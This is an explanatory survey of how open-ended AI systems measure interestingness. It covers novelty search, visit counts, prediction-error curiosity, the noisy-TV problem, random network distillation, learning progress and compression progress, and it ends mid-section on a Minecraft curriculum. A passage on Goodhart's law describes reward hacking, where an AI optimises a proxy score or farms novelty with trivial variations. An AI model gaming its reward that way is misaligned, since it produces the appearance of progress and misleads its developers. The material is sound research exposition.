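# Human Judgement and Intrinsic Motivation as Measures of Interest in Open-Ended AI

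## Why does an open-ended AI system need a measure of what is interesting?

An open-ended AI system keeps producing things, such as skills, game strategies, designs or mathematical conjectures, that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. The term "open-ended" became common among artificial-life researchers, who wanted to reproduce the way biological evolution keeps producing new forms. Machine-learning researchers now use it for programs that would keep learning with no fixed end point. Such a program has to repeatedly choose what to try next, and most of its options are a waste of effort. Interestingness is the usual name for the quality that makes an option worth learning or exploring next, beyond being new or learnable.

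### Learning from a given reward

For most AI agents the problem never comes up, because a designer has settled it beforehand. The standard method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic loop. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a new state and a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions, and training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

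r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. An expert wrote the reward function for the task, perhaps as a game score or as the distance left to a goal, and it stays fixed. This is extrinsic reward, a score for reaching a goal set from outside the agent.

An intrinsic reward is a score the agent computes from its own experience, with no outside task. Aubret and colleagues compare two students doing the same mathematics homework, one because it is interesting and the other for the grade. In a program, an extrinsic reward function gives the same reward for the same event however often the agent has encountered it, while an intrinsic one can give less for the hundredth visit to a room than for the first, because it compares the room with what the agent has already seen.

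Engineers often add intrinsic and extrinsic rewards together, r = αr_int + βr_ext, with weights α and β, usually to help the agent reach the extrinsic goal. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player scores only after a long and exact sequence of moves. An agent that acts at random almost never gets that far, so an intrinsic reward gives it something to learn from in the meantime. Engineers still judge the exploration by the game score.

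### An endless supply of tasks

A curriculum is the rule that decides which task an agent trains on next. In *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Narvekar (2018) studies curricula in which a series of simpler tasks leads up to a difficult target task. Such a curriculum is good if the agent masters the target sooner. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020) survey methods that fit the tasks to the agent's current abilities without a human teacher.

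Without a target, an open-ended system has nothing to check its curriculum against. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls agents that generate their own goals and learning signals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". According to *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (2022), the hope is that such an agent moves from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered every skill within reach. Learning skills in a poor order only delays the agent if the list of skills is finite, but if the list is endless, the agent may never get to anything useful.

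Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware. Each arrangement is new to the agent and learnable with practice, but none is worth learning. Ten different pieces laid in a row allow 3,628,800 orders, and adding pieces allows more. A curriculum based on learning progress favours tasks on which the agent is currently improving, so it can keep assigning these arrangements indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues do not think that a designer can fix this by writing the curriculum by hand, because the designer would have to rank a vast number of tasks by difficulty and match them to the agent's skill as it changes.

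A machine could enumerate true mathematical statements without end, as Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, but almost none of them would belong in a textbook. Once conjectures are easy to generate, the hard part is choosing among them. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) observe in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that many proposed measures of interest record how much a system gained from something only after it has trained on it. But no system can train on everything to find out what helps, so it needs a measure that predicts what will help before training.

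### A definition that depends on the observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system precisely. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, numbered in order of appearance. An observer looks at the first t artefacts and predicts a later one, number T. The observer's loss, ℓ(t, T), is the size of the error in that prediction, and E denotes the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if two conditions hold.

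Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stopped learning at any moment, any later artefact would eventually be followed by one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the observer can better predict any given future artefact after studying more of the artefacts that come before it.

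To illustrate the definition, Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft, observed by a mouse, a student of aerospace engineering and a superintelligent alien. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that after ten designs the student has an expected loss of 5 on design 20 and 8 on design 40. The later design is harder to predict, as novelty requires. After thirty designs, the student's expected loss on design 40 has dropped to 4, as learnability requires. If the same pattern holds along the whole sequence, the system is open-ended for the student.

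The mouse sees the same designs and cannot predict them either, but its predictions are no better after thirty designs than after ten, so learnability fails. The alien also sees the same designs, but it knows so much about aircraft that its loss stays close to zero for every one, so novelty fails. Hughes and colleagues still credit the alien with being able to analyse and understand the designs, but on a strict reading of the inequality it fails learnability too, because a loss already at its floor cannot fall.

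Neither novelty nor learnability is enough alone. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a television that shows uniform random static. An observer can learn the statistics of the static, but after that nothing more surprising appears. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, each switch may bring something unforeseen, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

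Whether a system counts as open-ended can also depend on the time horizon and the observer's skill. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on billions of task variants in a simulated 3D world, stops producing much novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over that horizon. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, would offer nothing new to an oracle that already knew perfect play, while its style eventually becomes too strange for an average human player to learn from. Hughes and colleagues do not think this makes the definition arbitrary, because once the observer is fixed, researchers can test by experiment whether a system is open-ended.

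Interestingness enters the two inequalities only through the loss, since the observer decides which mispredicted features of an artefact count as errors. A research student reading another laboratory's papers, for example, ignores the font and attends to the method. Suppose an agent sets ever larger tables with silverware, by ever more elaborate rules. It could pass both tests for an observer who scores predictions by the position of every fork, but the same tables would soon offer nothing of interest to an observer who cares only about what else the agent has become able to do. The definition relies on a notion of interest but leaves open where that notion comes from.

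Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without acquiring any information that improves its performance. They propose a rival definition for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward whose average it does not initially know. They define the bit-equivalent of a level of reward as the least information about the environment that an agent needs to pick an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended under their definition if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time.

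In one of Zhu and Van Roy's examples, an agent gains infinite information but needs very little of it to choose an action. The agent has a finite number of actions, each with a fixed reward that is some real number between 0 and 1, and it observes rewards without noise. A single try therefore reveals a number to unlimited precision, which is infinite information in the technical sense. Yet singling out one action among ten takes at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms), and the rest doesn't help the agent choose. The definition excludes this extra information by starting from a reward, but an agent with no outside task has no reward to start from. Their theory is also worked out only for bandits.

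### New, surprising, learnable, interesting

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013) wrote *Novelty or Surprise?* to distinguish two terms that researchers often use interchangeably. Something is new if memory holds nothing like it, and surprising if it contradicts a prediction. In the experiment behind *Novelty is not surprise*, which fitted a learning model to people's choices, novelty drove people to explore, while surprise changed how fast they revised what they had learned.

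An odometer reading can be new without being surprising or interesting. When a car's odometer passes from 48,317 to 48,318, the driver sees a reading that has never appeared before, but has predicted it exactly, learns nothing from it and does not care about it. Barto and colleagues suspect that surprise may always accompany novelty, at least in an agent that is constantly predicting. The odometer is an exception because the driver knows the rule that generates the readings. Each reading also counts as new only if memory stores whole readings and does not treat a near match as familiar.

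An event can be surprising without being new. Barto and colleagues give the example of a car door that turns out to be locked when its owner thought the key fob had just opened it. If the fob fails purely at random, once in a hundred presses, and the owner has seen a locked door a thousand times, another failure is not new. Its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the owner's model gave it, is still about 4.6 nats. Studying past failures would not help the owner predict the next one, so there is no reason to study them.

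Learnability alone is easiest to see in a physical skill. An agent that has handled the same spoon for months tries to balance it on the tip of its handle. It correctly expects the spoon to fall nine times in ten. With practice it succeeds more often, but the improvement serves no purpose. This could not happen if the agent were only making predictions, because an observer who is never wrong has nothing left to learn.

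It is more contentious to claim that something can be interesting without being new, surprising or learnable. A student may have known the statement of a famous unsolved problem for years but lack the mathematics to make any progress on it. The problem is neither new nor surprising to the student, and it is not learnable at present, but it is plainly worth pursuing. Zhang and colleagues leave room for such a case because they test learnability and interest separately. Hughes and colleagues leave much less room for it, because they treat the interesting parts of an artefact as those from which the observer chooses to learn.

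### Goodhart's law and two families of answer

One obvious approach, having the agent maximise a formula for interest, is subject to Goodhart's law, which is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the underlying observation about monetary policy in 1975.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in AI training. Developers cannot observe the objective they care about, so they optimise a proxy for it. At first, high proxy scores go with real quality, but further optimisation pushes the system towards unfamiliar outputs, whose scores depend mostly on superficial features. How bad this gets depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains that if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the true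 goal, selecting for ever higher scores eventually stops helping (the weak form of Goodhart's law) or makes the expected result worse (the strong form). The top scorers are then mostly cases whose proxy scores are far above their true value.

Zhang and colleagues apply Goodhart's law to novelty. Worthwhile discoveries tend to be new, so novelty is a reasonable way to describe them. But an agent rewarded for novelty can collect the reward by producing large numbers of trivial variations. Open-ended systems are especially vulnerable to this because their optimisation has no set end point.

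Researchers have looked for a better measure in two places, one of which is human judgement. Some methods use people's ratings or the artefacts that people single out, such as the theorems that mathematicians list as main results in Gangloff's study. Others use a foundation model, which is a large model pretrained on broad human-made data, such as a language model trained on text. People write constantly about what fascinates and what bores them, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a model trained on this writing has learned people's sense of what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues' system prompts a language model to pick out the tasks that people would find interesting.

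The other family has the agent compute the signal from its own experience. It might measure how rarely it has met a situation, how wrong its prediction was, how much an observation changed its beliefs, or how quickly it is improving. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rationale is that how interesting something is depends on the learner's current state, which may be very different for a person and a program. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the observer is a human in the first family, either directly or through a model of human writing, and the agent itself in the second. Both families give the agent a proxy to maximise, so they are both vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

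## How do novelty and prediction-error rewards work, and why does noise mislead them?

The simplest forms of intrinsic motivation reward an agent for whatever is unfamiliar. A program can estimate unfamiliarity by comparing a result with an archive of earlier results, counting visits to a situation, checking a prediction against what happened, or testing how well one neural network has learned to copy another. Random noise can mislead all four methods because it can stay unfamiliar forever even though it contains nothing to learn.

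### Distance to an archive

Novelty search comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly copies the best candidates in a population of solutions, making small random changes. The best candidates are normally those closest to a goal. *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) instead scored candidates on how different they were. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) described the method in full and tested it on simulated robots.

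The program stores a short description of how each candidate behaved, such as the spot where a robot ended up. To score a new behaviour x, it finds the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ, in the archive and the current population, and averages the distances to them:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

If k is 3 and the nearest behaviours lie at distances 2, 4 and 6, the score is 4. High scorers reproduce. Any behaviour that scores above a threshold also enters the archive, so later copies of it score low.

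Lehman and Stanley's main test was a maze with dead ends that run close to the goal. A search that rewarded robots for finishing near the goal filled up with robots stuck in those dead ends, and it solved the harder of two mazes in only 3 of 40 runs. Selecting robots at random solved it in 4 of 40. Novelty search, which scored each robot by how far it finished from other robots, solved it in 39 of 40. Once the dead ends were full of earlier robots, finishing there again earned little, so the search spread into the rest of the maze.

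Then Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander off into unlimited empty space. Novelty search solved this open maze in 5 of 100 runs. A robot that leaves through the gap at a slightly different angle ends somewhere new and earns a good score, although it has learned nothing about getting through a maze. Zhang and colleagues warn about this flood of trivial variations, which can occur without any randomness in the environment. Goal-based search did no better, solving the open maze in only 2 of 100 runs.

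A large space of possible behaviours is not enough to cause the flood. In another experiment, with the outer walls back in place, Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one, which allows far more ways of being different. Novelty search performed about as well as before. They credit their method of evolving the robots' neural networks, which starts with small networks and adds to them gradually, so simple behaviours tend to come before chaotic ones. A robot in the walled maze also had to learn to steer around obstacles to reach anywhere new, whereas in the open maze it could reach new places without that skill.

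The distance function also depends on a human decision. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by final position because the task was to reach a place, and they write that the measure has to suit the domain, just as a goal-based score does. They also tried describing robots only by their distance from the goal, so two robots at opposite ends of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from it. With that description, novelty search succeeded in 11 of 40 runs.

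### Visit counts

In a world with few states, an agent can count its visits to each one. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives two common rewards for a state s with visit count n(s): 1/n(s) and 1/√n(s). Both equal 1 on the first visit. On the hundredth, 1/n(s) is 0.01 and 1/√n(s) is 0.1.

Counting visits doesn't measure novelty well when the agent sees through a camera or a game screen, because almost every image differs from all earlier ones in some pixel, so nearly every count stays at one. Pseudo-counts address this by using a model that estimates how probable an image is given what the agent has seen so far. The agent uses the change in that estimate to calculate an equivalent number of visits, so a new image can have a count above zero if it resembles earlier ones. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues used pseudo-counts to explore 15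 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which random play almost never scores. Burda and colleagues describe this as the best result at the time.

Noise can also mislead count-based rewards. A television showing white noise produces a different image at every step, so an agent that counts exact images receives the full first-visit reward for as long as it keeps watching. A pseudo-count helps only if its model treats different images of static as similar.

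### Prediction error

An agent can also learn a world model, which takes the current observation and the agent's action and predicts the next observation. What the agent stores is the model's weights. After each step it compares the prediction with what it then observed, and its reward is the surprisal:

r = −log p(next observation | current observation, action)

In many systems, the reward is a squared prediction error. If the model's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, surprisal equals the squared distance between guess and outcome, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. The agent also trains the model on each new observation, so familiar events should gradually stop producing reward.

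Rewarding an agent for prediction error goes back at least to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber on curiosity and boredom in neural controllers. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, describes how irreducible noise keeps the prediction error high, so an agent can become fixed on the noise. Schmidhuber's alternative was to reward the reduction in error, now called learning progress.

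Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, kept prediction error as the reward but changed what the model predicts. In their example, an agent watches leaves move in a breeze. The leaves don't affect the agent, but if it predicts pixels, it will keep earning reward for watching them because it can never predict where every leaf will be.

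Their agent therefore turns each image into a shorter list of numbers, its features, written φ(s) for an observation s. One network, the inverse model, looks at the features of two successive observations and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training this network encourages the features to keep what helps to identify the action, such as a change of viewpoint, and gives them no reason to keep the leaves. A second network, the forward model, predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is proportional to the squared error of that prediction:

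r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and η is a scaling constant.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze built from the video game *Doom*, where the agent received one point for reaching a goal and nothing before that. From the most distant starting room, the shortest route took about 350 steps. The agent with the feature-based reward achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs. An agent with no curiosity reward and an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels never succeeded. When the start was 270 steps away, the pixel-predicting agent could reach the goal, but it did much worse after Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of its view with white noise. The feature-based agent still usually succeeded with the noise.

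This protects against noise that the agent's actions do not influence. It protects much less against a device that produces random output whenever the agent presses a button, because the inverse model can infer the button press only from that output.

### A large-scale study without outside reward

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) studied how agents behave when prediction error is their only reward. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a two-player version of *Pong*, two physics simulations and two 3D mazes. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents, not to train them.

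They also removed the signal that tells an agent its game has ended, because that signal gives away part of the task. In the brick-breaking game *Breakout*, for instance, an agent that receives one point for every step it stays alive will achieve a high score. Without the signal, losing a life just returns the agent to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well.

Burda and colleagues compared predictions of raw pixels with predictions of three kinds of features. Predicting pixels worked badly everywhere. Agents using features from Pathak and colleagues' inverse model outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. Features from a network with fixed random weights did almost as well, at 70%. Features from a network trained to compress images performed well but were less stable. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained in 2,048 parallel copies of the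 game discovered 11 levels, whereas Pathak and colleagues' earlier agent had crossed about 30% of the first level. Two curiosity-driven agents playing *Pong* learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game emulator malfunctioned.

These agents often raised the score without ever seeing it. Burda and colleagues think this may be because designers arrange games so that a player who makes progress keeps meeting new things. In *Breakout*, each hit leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks, so an agent looking for unpredictable patterns also collects points. A curious agent could do worse than a random one when the score had little to do with exploration or the agent explored poorly. Most of these environments already reflected human judgement of what makes a game worth playing, so the results are weaker evidence about curiosity in a world that nobody designed.

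Burda and colleagues then tested the noisy-TV problem, the tendency of a surprise-seeking agent to stay with a source of random, unlearnable noise. The problem had until then been mostly a thought experiment. They used a maze of nine rooms and, for this test, included an outside reward of one point for reaching a goal in the farthest room. An agent trained only on that point never found the goal, but with the curiosity reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

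They had built the television because they had not noticed the problem in ordinary games. Two months later, the paper on random network distillation reported it in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In this experiment, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard way to stop agents from memorising exact sequences of moves. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so its error there stayed high. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two other Atari games, *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

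### Surprisal as information gain plus noise

In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove a result that shows where noise enters the reward. Let h be everything the agent has seen and done so far, s its next observation, and θ the unknown facts that determine how its environment works. Suppose the agent uses Bayes' rule to predict as well as possible from its prior beliefs and experience. Its average surprisal is then the entropy H(s | h), which measures how uncertain the next observation is.

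Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about θ. Its average is the drop in uncertainty about the observation that would follow if someone told the agent what θ is:

I(s; θ | h) = H(s | h) − H(s | h, θ)

Rearranging gives their result:

expected surprisal = I(s; θ | h) + H(s | h, θ)

The last term is the entropy of irreducible noise, the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew everything about how its environment works. Learning lowers the information term, because there is less left to find out, but doesn't change the noise term. An agent that maximises the sum can therefore raise its total by seeking out noise.

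Suppose a screen shows the result of a new fair coin flip each time an agent looks at it, and the agent already knows the coin is fair. Each result has a surprisal of −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit, so a hundred looks yield 100 bits. The agent's beliefs about its world do not change, so the information gain is zero and all 100 bits are noise.

A closed drawer next to the screen holds one of eight equally likely objects, and the object never changes. Opening the drawer yields −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits of surprisal. All 3 bits are information gain, because an agent that already knew the contents would not be surprised. Later looks yield nothing, so over a hundred looks the agent receives a surprisal reward of 100 bits from the coin and 3 from the drawer.

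If it takes four steps to walk to each new drawer and open it, exploring yields 0.75 bits of surprisal a step, less than the 1 bit a step from watching the coin on the screen. An agent that maximises surprisal therefore does better by staying at the screen, however many unopened drawers remain. An agent rewarded for information gain would receive no reward at the screen, so it would keep opening drawers.

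Many observations contain both noise and something the agent can learn. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and the agent does not know which. It expects heads with probability 3/4, so its expected surprisal on the first flip is about 0.81 bits. If it knew which coin it had, its expected surprisal would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, an average of 0.5 bits. That 0.5 bits is noise, and the other 0.31 bits are information gain. The information gain disappears as the agent becomes sure which coin it has. If the coin turns out to be fair, the expected noise rises from 0.5 bits to 1 bit per flip.

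The equation assumes a perfect Bayesian predictor, which no trained network is. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks some information or is too simple for the task, or training failed to find the best version of the model. Roughly, the first corresponds to the equation's information term and the second to its noise term. The equation leaves out the other two. An agent that sees only part of its environment, or whose network is too small, can therefore get stuck on something entirely regular because its model cannot predict it.

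### Information gain as the ideal reward

The obvious remedy for noise is to reward only the information term. After each observation, the agent's reward would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its new and old beliefs about θ, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Opening the drawer moves its beliefs from one-eighth on each object to certainty about one of them, so the reward is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A flip of the fair coin leaves its beliefs unchanged, so the reward is zero. Elmoznino and colleagues, citing earlier work by Yi Sun and colleagues, treat information gain as the theoretically optimal reward for exploration because it leads an agent to the true workings of its environment as fast as possible.

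To compute it, an agent needs an explicit description of every way its environment might work, a probability for each, and a way to update those probabilities after every observation. This is easy for a drawer with eight possible objects. A building with 100 doors, each locked or unlocked, has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible arrangements. An agent can keep 100 separate probabilities if the locks are independent, but if any lock may depend on the others, it may need a probability for every arrangement. For an agent that learns from a game screen, nobody can list all the possibilities.

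Researchers therefore use approximations. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of a simulated zebrafish, includes one called disagreement. This method trains three world models from different random starting weights and uses the variance among their predictions as the reward. The predictions tend to differ in a situation that none of the models has learned about. After enough coin flips, models trained on squared error should all predict the same image, halfway between heads and tails. That prediction is wrong at every flip, but the reward fades because the models' predictions match.

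Another approach is to estimate information gain using a sequence model that learns from its context without changing its weights. But Elmoznino and colleagues prove that such a model's prediction errors cannot give an unbiased estimate in general environments.

Even a perfect estimate would not measure interest. Like the endless silverware arrangements, a million drawers of assorted screws would keep an agent busy, because it would gain 3 bits of information from each drawer if each held one of eight equally likely kinds of screw.

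### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation as a cheaper way to avoid the coin. The agent stores two neural networks. The target network receives random weights at the start and never changes. It turns any observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. The predictor network learns to produce the same numbers, and it trains only on observations that the agent has actually made. The reward is the squared difference between the two outputs:

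r = ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

Here f is the target and f̂ is the predictor. The difference between them is small on observations like those the predictor was trained on, and usually large on unfamiliar ones. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit they included, the smaller the predictor's error on new examples of that digit.

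The agent does not have to predict what happens next, so the randomness of an outcome is no longer a source of error. A screen that shows coin flips has only two images, heads and tails, so the predictor soon learns the target's output for both and the reward falls to almost nothing. White noise is harder because even a screen of 42 by 42 black or white pixels has about 10⁵³¹ possible images, and the agent will practically never see the same one twice. Whether the reward fades then depends on how well the predictor generalises from the static it has seen to new static.

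Trained on this reward alone, agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. Burda and colleagues then combined the reward with the game score and tested it on six Atari games where points are rare. For comparison, they trained an agent whose intrinsic reward was the error in predicting the next observation, and one with no intrinsic reward. These were the final average scores:

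| Game | Random network distillation | Next-observation error | No intrinsic reward | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, rewarding the agent for error in predicting the next observation worked worse than giving it no intrinsic reward, which is consistent with the agent that kept going back and forth at the boundary between two rooms. Both intrinsic rewards helped a great deal in *Venture*. Neither helped in *Pitfall!* or *Solaris*, so these games required more than avoiding noise.

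*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports two other weaknesses. The method depends on a suitable choice of random weights for the target network, and its reward disappears over time as the predictor learns to generalise. The reward should fade in a room the agent has fully explored, but a predictor that generalises too well can also remove the reward for places the agent has never seen. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) replaces the target's fixed output with samples from a normal distribution to make the reward more consistent and its decline easier to analyse.

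Burda and colleagues report that the reward works for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for long-term plans. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent has to pass through two doors at the end, so it must save two keys by leaving two easier doors closed. Opening an easy door earns an immediate reward, and the agent rarely learned to hold back.

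Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often began to interact with dangerous parts of the game. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates, and stepped on and off vanishing bridges. The researchers suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's past experience, so they still produce a reward after the safer parts of the game have become familiar.

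## What do learning progress and artificial boredom add?

Prediction error measures how badly an agent predicts something at one moment. Learning progress is the recent change in how well the agent predicts something or succeeds at a task, so measuring it requires comparing at least two moments. This comparison can distinguish something hard that the agent is learning from something hard that it will never learn, such as predicting the next image on a television showing static.

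### From errors to improvements

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) traces the idea back to his first curiosity system, which he dates to 1990. That system rewarded the prediction errors of a neural network. He calls this optimistic because it assumed the network would improve wherever its error was high.

His 1991 proposal rewarded the improvements instead. It added a second network, which learned to predict how the first one would change. Noise pushed the first network in different directions but changed it little in the long run, and the second network could learn this. The agent's reward was proportional to the long-term change that the second network predicted, so noise soon brought it no reward.

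Elmoznino and colleagues give a modern version of the reward, for a model that assigns probabilities to observations:

r = log p_after(s) − log p_before(s)

Here s is the agent's latest observation, and the two probabilities are the ones the model assigns to s after and before training on it. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1/4 to a door being open, and 1/2 after training on the observation that it is open. The reward is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit. For the fair coin on the screen, both probabilities are 1/2, so the reward is zero.

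This reward takes a lot of computation, because the agent has to retrain its model and test it again to find out how useful each observation was. For models that learn from their context, Elmoznino and colleagues propose a substitute that takes less. It measures how much worse the model predicts the rest of an episode when one observation is missing from its context. This substitute has its own bias. Seeing where a moving ball is helps the model predict where it will be a moment later, so the agent earns a reward even if it already knows everything about how balls move.

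### Interest as compression progress

Schmidhuber later restated the idea in terms of data compression. A model that predicts well can also compress well, by giving short codes to likely events. His agent stores everything it has observed and done, the history h, and keeps trying to improve a compressor p. If C(p, h) is the number of bits the compressor needs for the history, the reward is the number of bits that the latest improvement saves:

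r(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤ t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤ t+1))

The old compressor, p(t), and the new one, p(t+1), must both encode the same history, up to step t+1. Otherwise the bits needed to encode new observations would hide the saving from better compression.

Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 readings of a light that is either on or off. If the light alternates, the agent needs 1,000 bits to store the readings until it notices the pattern. It can then store a rule of perhaps 40 bits instead, and its reward is the 960 bits saved. Further alternation brings no reward because the rule won't get any shorter. If a fair coin controls the light, the readings take about 1,000 bits however long the agent studies them, so the reward is again zero. The agent therefore gets no reward from either mastered material or pure noise, because it can't compress either any further.

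Schmidhuber defines something's subjective beauty as its compressibility, and its interestingness as the rate at which that compressibility grows, so a beautiful thing can be boring. In his example of choosing a song, one that the listener has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality sounds arbitrary. The best choice has some unexpected harmonies whose pattern the listener can quickly learn.

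How interesting data is to an agent depends as much on the agent's abilities as on the data. The digits of π look random to any simple statistical learner, although a very short program computes them all. An agent that can only learn statistics would get bored with π as quickly as with coin flips, while one that can search for programs might find the short program and make a lot of learning progress.

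Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains science, art and jokes, but the evidence he offered in 2008 was anecdotal. For example, while learning to juggle in front of a mirror, he noticed himself grinning whenever he improved. He suggested controlled experiments to test whether people's enjoyment is strongest when their predictions are improving fastest.

### What artificial boredom is

Artificial boredom lowers the value of an activity once the agent has stopped learning from it. Schmidhuber's agent needs no extra component for this, because the learning algorithm that maximises its reward moves it from activities that no longer produce reward to ones that still do. The agent may leave because it has mastered the activity, or because long experience suggests that it never will. It may also leave something it could learn if another activity offers more progress for the same effort.

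Habituation differs from artificial boredom because the response weakens simply through repetition of the stimulus. The visit-count reward 1/√n behaves this way. On an agent's 400th attempt at a difficult jump, the reward is 0.05 whether the agent is still improving or stopped improving at the 50th attempt. Artificial boredom would set in only if the agent had stopped improving.

A fixed time limit doesn't account for learning either. An agent that gave every activity 100 attempts would waste 90 on a skill it had learned in 10, and would give up too early on a skill that takes 500.

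*Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) mentions boredom, confusion and frustration among the emotions that accompany learning. Artificial boredom, by contrast, is a fall in a number, and an agent need not feel anything for it to work. Human boredom also doesn't always signal a lack of learning, since a student can be bored by a lesson that is still teaching them something.

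### A robot that divides up its experience

In 2007 Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner published a learning-progress system for robots. According to Desvaux and colleagues, who include Oudeyer, one module predicts what the robot will sense after an action, such as what it will see after moving a leg. A second module tracks how the prediction errors change and gives a reward proportional to their decrease. The robot mostly chooses actions with high estimated progress, but it chooses partly at random so that it can find new activities worth learning.

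Nobody tells the robot where one activity ends and the next begins, so it gradually divides its experience into regions and estimates progress in each. It needs some such division because a robot that kept only one overall record could earn a reward just by changing activity. If its average error were 0.9 while it watched a flickering light and 0.1 while it faced a blank wall, turning from the light to the wall would look like progress of 0.8, although the robot had learned nothing.

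When progress is measured separately for each region, the robot compares its errors at the wall only with earlier errors at the wall, and does the same for the light. Its errors have not changed in either place, so both activities are boring. If its error when pushing a ball has dropped from 0.6 to 0.4, progress there is 0.2, and the robot will favour the ball until that error levels off too. In a playground experiment, a robot moved from simple activities to more complex ones by itself.

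### Choosing tasks by learning progress

A curriculum can measure an agent's progress at completing tasks instead of its progress at predicting. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) tried this at OpenAI with the video game *Minecraft*, in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. Their agent had five minutes to obtain an item that the program selected from a set of 107. Some items, such as dirt, are easy to find, but others, such as a diamond, require the agent to gather many other materials and make tools first.

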